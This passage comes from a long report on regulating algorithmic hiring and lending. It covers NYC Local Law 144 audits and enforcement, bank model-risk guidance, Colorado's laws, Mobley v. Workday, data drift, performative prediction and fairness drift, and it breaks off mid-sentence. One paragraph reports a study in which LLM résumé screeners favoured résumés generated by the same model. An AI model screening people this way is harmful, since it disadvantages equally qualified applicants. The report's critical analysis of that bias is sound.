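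The hiring funnel described earlier is another hard case. A recruiter who opens only the top 60 of 700 ranked files seems to be relying on the output alone, since only the score eliminated the other 640. But the employer could answer that the ranking only set the reading order and the recruiter was free to read more files.

### What the audit and the notice contain

The auditor of a covered tool calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by each combination of the two. The law does not require figures for age or disability. If the tool only gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss differences between groups among the highest scorers. Suppose 700 applicants are split evenly between two groups, and 175 from each group score above the median. The published ratio is 1. If the recruiter reads only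 the top 60 files, and 45 of them come from one group and 15 from the other, the ratio for those files is 0.33.

Auditors must have had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool, and no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. An employer may rely on an audit of other employers' records if it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool, according to Mondaq's *New York City Releases New Guidance*. The law requires no particular action in response to bad results.

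Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Candidates may ask for another selection method, but *Null Compliance* points out that the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability. The only sure way to avoid the tool is not to apply. Employers that break the law face fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

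### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for these audits and notices at 391 employers as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Of these employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Only 11 had posted both in a form that the researchers judged to comply with the law. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for shops or warehouses. In addition, 124 had no vacancy in the city at the time. By early November 2024, 16 months after enforcement began, researchers trying to collect every published audit had found only 116.

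These figures do not mean that 95 per cent of employers broke the law. An employer that has posted nothing may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have sent its notices by email, put its audit where applicants can't find it, or paid for an audit and kept the results private. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies. *Null Compliance* calls this state of public knowledge "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but not the violations, because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

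The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, an effect of the law that would not appear in a count of published audits.

The audits employers published had suspiciously good results. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. People in the audit industry, interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues, said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Auditors have a commercial interest in the view that tools need auditing, and their impressions are weaker evidence than figures would be. But employers' incentives support the auditors' account. Publishing a low ratio gives a rejected applicant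 evidence for a lawsuit, while *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year.

The legal risk of publishing has since grown. In December 2025 New York State amended its human rights law to expressly recognise disparate impact, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An employer that keeps using a tool after a bad audit therefore complies with the city's law but builds up evidence against itself under state law.

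### The Comptroller's audit and enforcement since

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement over the two years to June 2025. It found that the department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, operators misrouted 75 per cent of them, and those calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was advised to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

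The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 possible violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. Nobody has tested these findings in a hearing, and one company could account for several of them. All 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so neither review provides information about companies that had posted nothing.

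The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is what one would expect if complaints don't reach it and silence is ambiguous. It also said it lacked resources, with some justification. In June 2025 its commissioner had told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga, 2025). The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up ways to find violations without them.

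A new commissioner, Sam Levine, has made the department much more aggressive. In September 2026 it announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay. On 1 October it joined two other city agencies in warning that companies cannot escape responsibility by relying on an algorithm, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). But WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), published on 26 November, mentions Local Law 144 only as a law the department enforces and gives no example of a case under it.

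The definition is also likely to stay the same for now. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, lists no change to the rule on hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

### The banking guidance that leaves out simple rules and generative AI

American bank regulators chose which systems to cover mainly by the type of technology. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued new guidance on model risk, which is the risk of losses and bad decisions from faulty or misused models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, describes sound practice. Banks should generally test a model before first use, have independent experts challenge it,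 compare its predictions with what happened and keep monitoring it. The guidance replaced SR 11-7, from 2011, and a 2021 statement on models that help banks comply with anti-money-laundering law.

SR 26-2 defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The 2011 definition had not required the method to be complex. The new one excludes simple arithmetic, and also deterministic rule-based software, which applies fixed instructions, if no such theory underlies it. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. Applied to the parts of a loan decision, the definition gives these results:

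| Part of the process | In scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard fitted to past repayments | Yes | Its points come from a statistical method |
| Model built from decision trees | Yes | It estimates risk from data |
| Refusal of anyone in insolvency proceedings | No | It is a fixed rule |
| Cap on the loan at a multiple of income | No | It is simple arithmetic |
| Language model that summarises applications | No | It is generative AI |

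Earnest's old scorecard is harder to classify because people chose its variables and weights by judgement. The guidance allows for some models based on expert judgement, but a bank would still have to decide whether that judgement counts as a theory.

There is a sensible reason to treat fixed rules differently. A ban on lending to insolvent applicants predicts nothing, so a bank can't compare it with later outcomes as it can a predicted default rate. However, Robodebt's averaging rule consisted of a division and a comparison, and MiDAS ran on branching if-then questions, so a bank could easily class similar software as outside the definition. The averaging rule still contained an estimate, because it assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight. Someone might argue that this assumption was an economic theory and brought the rule into scope, but the people who write such a rule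 are unlikely to notice that they have made an assumption.

The agencies attribute the revision to 15 years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling. They want each bank's effort to match its risks, and expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". That would justify avoiding detailed requirements, but SR 26-2 contains only general principles, such as understanding a model's limitations and checking its results, which suit a language model as well as a regression. The exclusion may not matter much for credit scores yet, since the banks in the European Central Bank's workshops had not used generative AI for them. The OCC's later guide for examiners also covers part of what SR 26-2 leaves out.

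Exclusion from the guidance also matters less than exclusion from a binding law would. SR 26-2 states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, even for models within its scope. Examiners can still act when poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely, so a broad standard still applies even though the guidance is voluntary.

### Colorado's two laws

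Colorado based its first definition on the importance of the decision. Its 2024 act covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or insurance. An output could be a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and was capable of altering it. That test would have covered both the hiring tool with a weight of 32 per cent and the one with 34. Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to manage the risks, assess the system's impact every year and explain unfavourable decisions, with some relief for small firms.

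Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations. He worried about its effect on the state's technology industry, and objected that it regulated the results of using AI whether or not anyone intended to discriminate. The second objection is weaker than it seems, because American disparate impact law has done the same since *Griggs*. Companies had a stronger complaint about the duty of care. Because it was a standard, they would have to pay for assessments without knowing how much care was enough. The act's defenders wanted companies to look for discrimination before it did harm, since a rejected applicant seldom knows that a model was involved.

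Legislators postponed the act and then replaced it before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, dates from 14 May 2026 and comes into force on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI/ADMT Use*. It drops the high-risk category and the duty of care, covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, and relies on notice and human review. Companies can plan for these duties, and inspectors can check them. Notice and review work one case at a time, though, so they can miss a pattern of discrimination. Discrimination law still applies, but someone has to discover the pattern before suing over it.

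To judge whether a tool's influence is material, an employer could hide the tool's score from recruiters in a random sample of files. If they chose almost the same people without it, the tool would have little influence. If 30 decisions in every 100 changed, its influence would be hard to deny. Without such a test, the judgment depends on the employer's description of its own process. That description is poor evidence, because people can follow advice they consider unimportant, as some participants did in the University of Washington experiment. Colorado's Attorney General has issued draft rules to implement the law, and these could settle some cases before they reach a court.

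### Mobley v. Workday and the responsibility of vendors

Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, but most of them rent their tools from vendors, which hold the code and the training data. *Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the vendor is also liable for the results. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a supplier of human resources software, in a federal court in California in 2023. He had sent more than 150 applications through its platform, according to National Law Review's *AI Employment Law*, and alleged that its screening had a disparate impact by race, age and disability.

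Mobley was not seeking a job at Workday itself, so he had to argue that the law covered it in some other role. In July 2024 the court rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency but let him proceed on the theory that it was the employers' agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf. At that stage the court had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, and it found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* notes that the ruling relied heavily on how automated the software was and how much authority it had.

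On 16 May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which other rejected applicants aged 40 or over can choose to join. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the group may include millions. Workday can contest the decision once the two sides have exchanged evidence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) mentions that some employers can switch the AI features on or off. Workday could therefore argue that two applicants who used the same website may not have faced the same decision rule.

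In January 2026 Workday tried to have the age claim dismissed by arguing that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had already taken that view, HR Dive reports. AARP, which represents older Americans, filed a brief opposing Workday's argument, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. On 6 March the court granted part of Workday's motion to dismiss and denied the rest, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Heather Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* sums up the order's effect as "not much, carry on". As of September 2026, the court had not ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate.

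The agent theory depends on much the same fact as New York's definition, which is how much employers let the software decide. An employer that calls its tool one input among several may avoid an audit, and the same description helps the vendor deny that it is an agent, so both have reason to play down the tool's role. The employer is still liable under discrimination law for its selection methods, even when a vendor supplies them, according to National Law Review. But a vendor that faced liability could correct the tool for all its customers at once. An audit under Local Law 144 would not have addressed Mobley's age claim, because the law covers only race, ethnicity and sex.

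### The defence of narrow definitions

A company can reasonably expect to know before it buys software whether it will need an audit. If Local Law 144 covered every use of data analytics in hiring, it could apply to a formula that sorts applicants by years of experience. Auditing even a simple tool costs money, so a small employer might go back to judging résumés by instinct, which the law doesn't require anyone to check for bias. New York's department also struggled to review 32 published audits, and a broader law could have given it thousands.

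These are good arguments for a narrow definition with a clear boundary. Local Law 144 doesn't have a clear boundary, because its scope depends on the weight of each criterion in a hiring decision, and many employers have probably never written those weights down. A threshold based on the number of employees is much easier to apply. Title VII covers employers with at least 15 employees and the federal age discrimination law those with at least 20, according to Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026). Such thresholds are arbitrary and leave applicants to smaller firms with less protection, but a company with 500 employees can't avoid the law by describing its software differently.

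Lawmakers can also cover more systems and require less of each company. According to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Connecticut's 2026 act applies to any technology that processes personal data and whose output is a substantial factor in an employment decision. The act requires notice but no audit, though courts may take an employer's bias testing into account. Illinois also covers generative AI, and forbids discriminatory effects without prescribing a test for them. These laws cost less per tool than New York's but produce less evidence, since applicants learn from a notice that a tool exists but not whom it rejects.

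Much of the trouble in New York comes from letting employers decide privately that they are exempt. The city could keep its definition but require any employer that considers its hiring software exempt to publish a short statement explaining why. This would cost far less than an audit, and a regulator could check answers like those of the 23 employers. An employer that published neither an audit nor a statement would either be using no such software or be breaking the law. Applicants could often tell the difference, because they would have just filled in a vendor's online form.

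## When the data change and the rule stays the same

An audit or an outcome test describes how a decision system treated the people who applied in one period. Afterwards the lender may keep the same model and cut-off, and the law the same requirement, while applicants and the economy change. Researchers call this drift. (They also use the word when a company replaces the model, which raises problems of its own.)

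### Three changes in the data

Let X be what a lender knows about an applicant, and Y whether that applicant would default. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) classifies changes by which probabilities move and which stay the same. In their pure forms, the three main ones are:

| Change | What moves | What stays the same | Visible before outcomes arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In who applies (covariate shift) | The mix of applicants, P(X) | The default rate among people with the same data, P(Y given X) | Yes |
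| In how often the outcome occurs (prior probability shift) | The overall default rate, P(Y) | What future defaulters and future payers look like, P(X given Y) | Partly |
| In the link between data and outcome (concept shift) | The default rate among people with the same data, P(Y given X) | The mix of applicants, P(X) | No |

A lender can spot a change in who applies by comparing this month's applications with last year's. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of rising wages, which move people into higher income bands. But if prices rise as fast as wages, an income of 5,000 buys less than it did, and the link between income and default has probably changed too. In practice, changes in who applies often come with changes in how applicants' details relate to default.

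A change in how often people default leaves a faint trace in the applications. Suppose that 60 per cent of future defaulters score below 600, and 20 per cent of future payers do. If 5 per cent of applicants will default, the share scoring below 600 is

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 20% = 22%

If 10 per cent will default, the share is 24 per cent, so the lender can work backwards from a share of 24 per cent to the new default rate of 10 per cent before any loan goes bad. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, show how to do this for each group separately, provided that future defaulters and future payers in the group still look like past ones. The lender can't confirm this from the applications alone, because a change in who applies could also have produced the 24 per cent.

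*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that the link between the data and the outcomes can change while the distribution of the data, leaving aside the outcomes, stays exactly the same. A lender then has to wait for borrowers to miss payments before it can detect the change, and under one definition given earlier, a loan must be 18 months old before it counts as good.

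### The population stability index

Lenders commonly watch for drift with the population stability index. An analyst divides the scores into bands and compares e, the share of applicants in each band when the lender built the model, with a, the share now:

index = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

By custom, a result below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. With three bands, the index behaves like this:

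| Share with low, middle and high scores | Index | Customary reading |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50%, 30% (when the lender built the model) | 0 | |
| 30%, 50%, 20% | 0.08 | No substantial change |
| 35%, 50%, 15% | 0.19 | Small change |
| 40%, 50%, 10% | 0.36 | Substantial change |

In the second row, the share of low scorers has grown by half, but the index is still too low to trigger an alarm. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* reports another criticism, that the fixed levels are the same for every sample size. With ten bands and two samples of 100 people each from an unchanged population, chance alone gives an index of about 0.18 on average. With 10,000 people in each sample, it gives about 0.002. If a band is empty in one sample but not the other, the index is infinite.

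A more serious weakness is that the formula contains no outcomes. Take the scorecard from the first section, and suppose a recession doubles the odds of default at every score while the same sorts of people keep applying. Scores and ranking do not move, a equals e in every band, and the index is exactly zero. Yet at the cut-off of 559 the odds of repayment have fallen from 12 to 1 to 6 to 1, so the risk of default has risen from 7.7 to 14.3 per cent. The lender used to break even there. For every 100 it lends at the cut-off, it now makes

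5 × 6/7 − 60 × 1/7 = −4.3

Each 20-point increase on this scale doubles the odds, so the new break-even score is 579. The lender loses money on nearly everyone it approves with a score between 559 and 579.

The index works little better when the applications do contain a trace of the change. In the earlier example, a doubling of the default rate from 5 to 10 per cent raised the share of applicants below 600 from 22 to 24 per cent. With one band on each side of 600, the index is about 0.002.

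### The outcomes of refused applicants

A lender's own decisions also shape its data, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If its model underestimates a group's risk, the lender discovers the error when it makes the loans and loses money. But if the model overestimates the risk, the lender refuses the group and gets no repayment data that could reveal the error. A group that was risky when the lender built the model may since have become safe, and the lender would go on refusing it.

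The lender can get the missing information by approving a random sample of applicants below the cut-off. At 543 points, the model in the earlier example predicts a default risk of 12.6 per cent and a loss of 3.20 per 100 lent, so 500 loans of 2,000 would cost the lender about 32,000. If the model is right, about 63 of the 500 borrowers will default. If their true risk is 7.7 per cent, about 38 will. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Defaults also harm the borrowers. Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and their credit bureau files may later show whether they repaid, but those loans are on another lender's terms.

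Missing outcomes can also affect groups unequally. *FairSense* (2025) simulated a lending system in which feedback between decisions and later data made the treatment of two groups increasingly different, until the system violated a requirement of equal approval rates. The simulation shows that this is possible, but not how often it happens in real lending.

### Applicants who adapt

People change their behaviour when they know the decision rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, "Jury" and "Contestant". Jury publishes a rule for accepting people and wants its decisions to be correct for Contestant's original data. Contestant can then change his data to be accepted, but does so only if acceptance is worth more to him than the change costs.

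In their example, a school notices that pupils do better when their parents own many books. Suppose the school wants families with more than 50 books, a place is worth 400 to each family, and a book costs 10. If the school sets the cut-off at 50, any family with more than ten books will buy enough to pass. If it sets the cut-off at 90, only families that started with more than 50 will do so. The school now admits the families it wanted, but a family that owned 60 books has to spend 300 on books it may never read, and is refused if it can't afford them.

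Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to design near-optimal rules for costs of this simple kind. They also proved that for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. Lenders have long cited gaming as a reason to keep their scores secret, but Hardt and colleagues note that secrets leak and that people can often infer a rule from its decisions.

Not all adaptation is gaming. Settling a default to gain SCHUFA points also reduces what a person owes, but avoiding inquiries about accounts or credit cards just for the points doesn't make them better able to repay.

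### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can alter the outcome even if nobody tries to game it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower more because it predicts a high risk of default. The higher payments then make default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the data that result from using it. Retraining a stable model on those data produces the same model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data resulting from a stable model's use therefore cannot refute it.

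A rule can be stable without being good. Suppose all of a lender's borrowers are alike, and 4 per cent default at a low interest rate but 12 per cent at a high one. The lender charges the high rate whenever the predicted risk is above 8 per cent. For every 100 lent, a repaid loan earns 8 at the low rate and 14 at the high rate, and a default loses 60.

| Predicted risk | Rate charged | Actual default rate | Profit per 100 lent |
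|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Low | 4% | 5.28 |
| 12% | High | 12% | 5.12 |

Both models are stable, and a regulator who checked would find both perfectly calibrated. But the model that predicts 12 per cent causes three times as many defaults as the other and earns the lender slightly less. The lender can't discover this from its own records, which contain only high-rate loans.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the smallest prediction error once its own effects are included. In this example, the optimal model predicts 4 per cent. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where methods that search for a stable model find the one with the largest error. Even an optimal model is not necessarily good for borrowers, because a lender could also reduce its prediction error by making default almost certain.

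Two older ideas from economics are related. The Lucas critique, published by Robert Lucas in 1976, holds that a model estimated under one policy is an unreliable guide to the effects of another, because the relationships it measured depend on how people behaved under the first. For example, records from before SCHUFA published its points may not show how people will behave now that they can look up what each criterion is worth. Goodhart's law, from a 1975 paper by the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". It is popularly stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

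Goodhart's law describes the school that counts books but not the lender that charges a high rate, because the lender's prediction comes true. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also warns against treating performative prediction as just another name for Goodhart's law.

### Credit scores during pandemic relief

The pandemic changed what an American credit score meant. The scores of homeowners who paused their mortgage payments under relief schemes rose by an average of 14 points, compared with 7 for other borrowers, according to a New York Fed analysis reported in Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021). Their credit reports showed them as if they were still paying. About 8 per cent were behind on their payments when they entered the schemes, and most of these borrowers were then listed as up to date. The Boston Fed's *Why did credit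 scores rise for households with low credit ratings* (2021) attributes the rise in scores among households with poor to fair ratings early in the pandemic mainly to lower credit card use.

When support ended, loans performed worse than borrowers' scores implied. Credit cards and personal loans opened in mid-2021 had late-payment rates typical of borrowers with scores 25 points lower, and for car loans the gap was 10 points, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in FOX 26 Houston's *Loan delinquencies could be early sign of economic trouble*. A 25-point difference on the scorecard's scale would multiply the odds of default by 2.4, so the doubling in the example above is plausible, though the article's scores may use a different scale.

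The same shift made statistics about risky borrowers misleading. Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024) found in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration* that the share of consumers with subprime scores (below 620) fell from about 23 to 18 per cent during the pandemic. By the third quarter of 2023, subprime borrowers were at least 30 days late on 15.2 per cent of their car loan balances, up from 12 per cent at the end of 2019. But when the researchers grouped borrowers by their scores from the end of 2019, the figure was 10.4 per cent. The rate for all borrowers was 3.5 per cent either way.

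Much of the apparent deterioration therefore came from people moving out of the subprime category, which left a riskier group behind. The 10.4 per cent figure probably overcorrects, because scores nearly four years old are worse at separating safe borrowers from risky ones. Driscoll and colleagues don't present it as the true rate. The migration also matters to lenders assessing people with high scores. The St. Louis Fed's *The Role of Credit Scores* (2023) suggests that people with high scores after the pandemic were less financially stable than people with similar scores in other periods.

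### Upstart's loans in 2021 and 2022

Upstart is an American company whose AI model sets the terms of loans that banks and investors fund. In March 2022, an analyst at Wedbush Securities warned that packages of Upstart's 2021 loans were deteriorating faster than those from the previous three years (S&P Global, 2022). Upstart's chief executive replied to such doubts that August in *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model* (Girouard, 2022), which showed that among almost two million loans made from 2018 to 2021, default rates still rose steadily from the company's safest risk grade to its riskiest. However, government payments pushed the overall default rate down in 2020, and it rose when the payments stopped in late 2021.

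Girouard said investors could expect 12 quarterly batches of loans to beat their target return and five to fall short. (The total of 17 is one more than the number of quarters in the period.) These were forecasts by a company that needed to reassure investors, but they fit the scorecard example, in which the model still ranks borrowers correctly while the lender misprices the loans. Funding problems continued, and Upstart reported 52 per cent less revenue in the last quarter of 2022 than a year earlier. Girouard blamed lenders' and investors' fear of losses in an uncertain economy, so drift in the model is at most part of the explanation.

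Upstart publishes an index of how far the economy has pushed defaults on its loans above or below their long-run average, which it sets at 1. The index rose from 1.39 in January 2026 to 1.53 in the reading published on 3 November (Upstart, 2026). The company uses early missed payments to update its estimate months before loans default. It then adjusts the approval and pricing of new loans, but it can't reprice old ones. A loan priced for a 10 per cent risk of default when the index was 1.39 would carry a risk of about 11 per cent at 1.53.

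### Application letters after ChatGPT

Language models weakened the link between a well-written job application and the applicant's ability. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short online jobs, gave some of its users a tool that writes a cover letter at a click. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined more than five million letters and measured how closely each one's wording matched the job post, much as simple résumé-matching software does. After the launch, the correlation between a close match and a callback fell by 52 per cent. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22 per cent, which favours people who already have a record on the site.

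Applicants wrote only 17 per cent of the letters with the tool, but employers could not tell which ones, and close matches lost value in the other letters too. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier and may explain part of the change. The human employers adjusted within a month, whereas screening software with a fixed decision rule would have kept rewarding the matching words.

The effect on who gets hired is less certain. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site and found that before language models, a letter one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker as much as bidding 26 dollars less. When they simulated a market in which letters carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Real letters may still carry some information, so the actual effect could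 be smaller.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) found in experiments with employers and start-up investors that applicants' access to ChatGPT made screening 4 to 9 per cent less accurate on average. But screening became more accurate for applicants from countries where English is not the main language, because the tool helped the experts among them more than the non-experts. A ban on AI-written applications could therefore hide the ability of some applicants who can express it better with the tool.

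When the screener is a language model, an applicant's choice of writing tool can affect their chances. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written by people and had several models produce new versions. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. Simple countermeasures, such as telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé, cut the bias by 17 to 63 per cent. The study used older models such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may behave differently. A bias audit that compares outcomes only by race and sex could miss this advantage.

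### Fairness at another time or place

Some fairness measures survive a change in default rates and others do not. Suppose a model refuses 75 per cent of future defaulters and 10 per cent of future payers in both groups, and 10 per cent of each group would default. It approves 83.5 per cent of each. If the default rate in group B then rises to 30 per cent, the share it refuses becomes

0.30 × 75% + 0.70 × 10% = 29.5%

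and it approves 70.5 per cent. The impact ratio drops from 1 to 0.84, though the error rates in each group have not changed. Asiaee and Aryan prove that this holds generally when only the groups' default rates change. They also prove that a useful model can't have equal approval rates both before and after, unless the two groups' rates move in one particular proportion.

A regulator therefore has to choose between approval rates, which drift with the economy, and error rates, which are steadier under this kind of change but depend on outcomes the lender never sees.

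Even error rates may not carry over to another place. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) trained models to predict income from the records of 80,000 Californians, then tested them in 11 other states. Under two standard methods of equalising error rates, the gap between groups exceeded the target in all 11. The populations probably differed in more than average income, which would violate the condition in Asiaee and Aryan's theorem.

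The best evidence from a deployed system comes from property tax in Cook County, Illinois. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) examines the county's switch to a machine-learning model for valuing homes. These valuations determine each owner's share of the tax. The old system overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones. In Chicago in 2020, the ratio of assessed value to sale price fell by about 0.43 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in price. The new model, introduced in 2021, removed about half of this bias. In the northern suburbs, where assessments were already fairly accurate, it made little difference in 2022.

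Assessments in the southern suburbs had been as unfair as those in Chicago, but the new model did not make them measurably fairer in 2023. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by only about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. These uneven increases reduced the bias from 0.46 to 0.38 while the 2017 assessments were still in force, without a change in any assessed value. The boom stalled in 2023, which left the new valuations too high where prices had risen fastest.

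Liu concludes that an evaluation of a single deployment may attribute the market's effects, good or bad, to the algorithm. The comparison is imperfect because the 2021 version in Chicago included a correction designed to prevent this bias and the later suburban versions did not. But the change in the south before any reassessment doesn't depend on that comparison, because the valuations had not changed.

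In credit, *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) found that the gap between racial groups in a model's decisions varied from about 1 to 3 percentage points across test years. The largest shifts came in 2020 and 2021, but the study simulated a recession for those years, so these shifts are weaker evidence than Liu's.

### When retraining helps and when it makes things worse

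A company can retrain its model on newer data, which works when the change comes from outside, lasts longer than it takes to collect outcomes, and affects people whose outcomes the company can see. The lender in the recession example could retrain once enough loans had gone bad and move its cut-off to 579. If the recession had ended by then, the lender would refuse people who had become safe again. Cook County had this problem in its southern suburbs, where the model was trained on data from a boom that was about to stall.

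Retraining can also improve a model's average performance without closing the gaps between groups. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed models that predict complications after surgery through 1.74 million operations at American veterans' hospitals over 11 years. A monitor triggered an update whenever predictions for patients as a whole became less accurate. When fairness was drifting, some updates restored it, but others widened the gaps by race or sex. A lender might avoid widening the gaps by recalibrating its model separately for each group, but in the United States that would be disparate treatment.

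Retraining can amplify an error when some outcomes are never observed. Suppose a lender serves 100 small towns in which every borrower has a 5 per cent risk of default. Each year it makes 20 loans in each town, and it stops lending in any town where three or more borrowers default. By chance, that happens in seven or eight towns in the first year. The lender gets no new data from those towns, so it never reverses the decision, and each year it drops more. After five years it has stopped lending in about a third of the towns, all of them as safe as the rest. Using more years of data would slow this down, but it would not restore lending in towns the lender had already dropped.

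Applicants' reactions can keep a retrained model from settling. If a résumé screener rewards certain keywords, applicants add them, and the retrained model stops rewarding them. Applicants then stop adding them, the keywords become informative again, and the next model rewards them. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data respond only mildly to changes in the model and the measure of error meets some technical conditions. Without those conditions, retraining may never settle.

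Even when retraining settles on a stable model, that model may assign every borrower the high rate. The lender could then retrain every month and get the same model each time. To find out that only 4 per cent of its borrowers would default at the low rate, it would have to override the model and offer some of them that rate.

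## When the model changes after the audit

A lender that retrains its own model knows when it did so. Many employers instead rent a language model from a company such as OpenAI or Google, which can change the model without telling them. An audit of a system built on a rented model covers only the version the auditor tested on a particular date, not the company or everything it sells under that model's name.

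The model behind an audited system can change in three ways:

- The deployer, the organisation that uses the model to decide about people, retrains it.
- The provider, the company that makes or serves the model, alters it but keeps its name. It might add a safety filter or move the model to different computers.
- The provider retires the model and offers a successor.

An employer knows when it retrains a model itself, and it usually hears when a new model replaces the one it uses. But if a model changes and keeps the same name, the change can go unnoticed by everyone except the provider. Such changes can spoil research as well as audits, as Meta's changes to its feed did during the 2020 election experiments.

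### The same audit a year later

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated one bias test over 13 months to see how long its results stayed true. Acting as a venture capital fund, a language model read a pitch for a language-learning tool, along with the founder's name and university, and decided whether to invest and how much. Each name suggested a man or a woman from one of six origin groups. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the rest the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology.

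Combining 36 names with six universities gave 216 founders. Each model judged every founder 25 times, making 5,400 decisions per run. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026. In October 2026 Facchini tested six models again, this time on six different pitches, which brought the total to 248,400 decisions.

Every model favoured founders from the elite universities. Facchini measured the size of this preference with Cohen's d, which compares the gap between two groups with the ordinary spread of the results:

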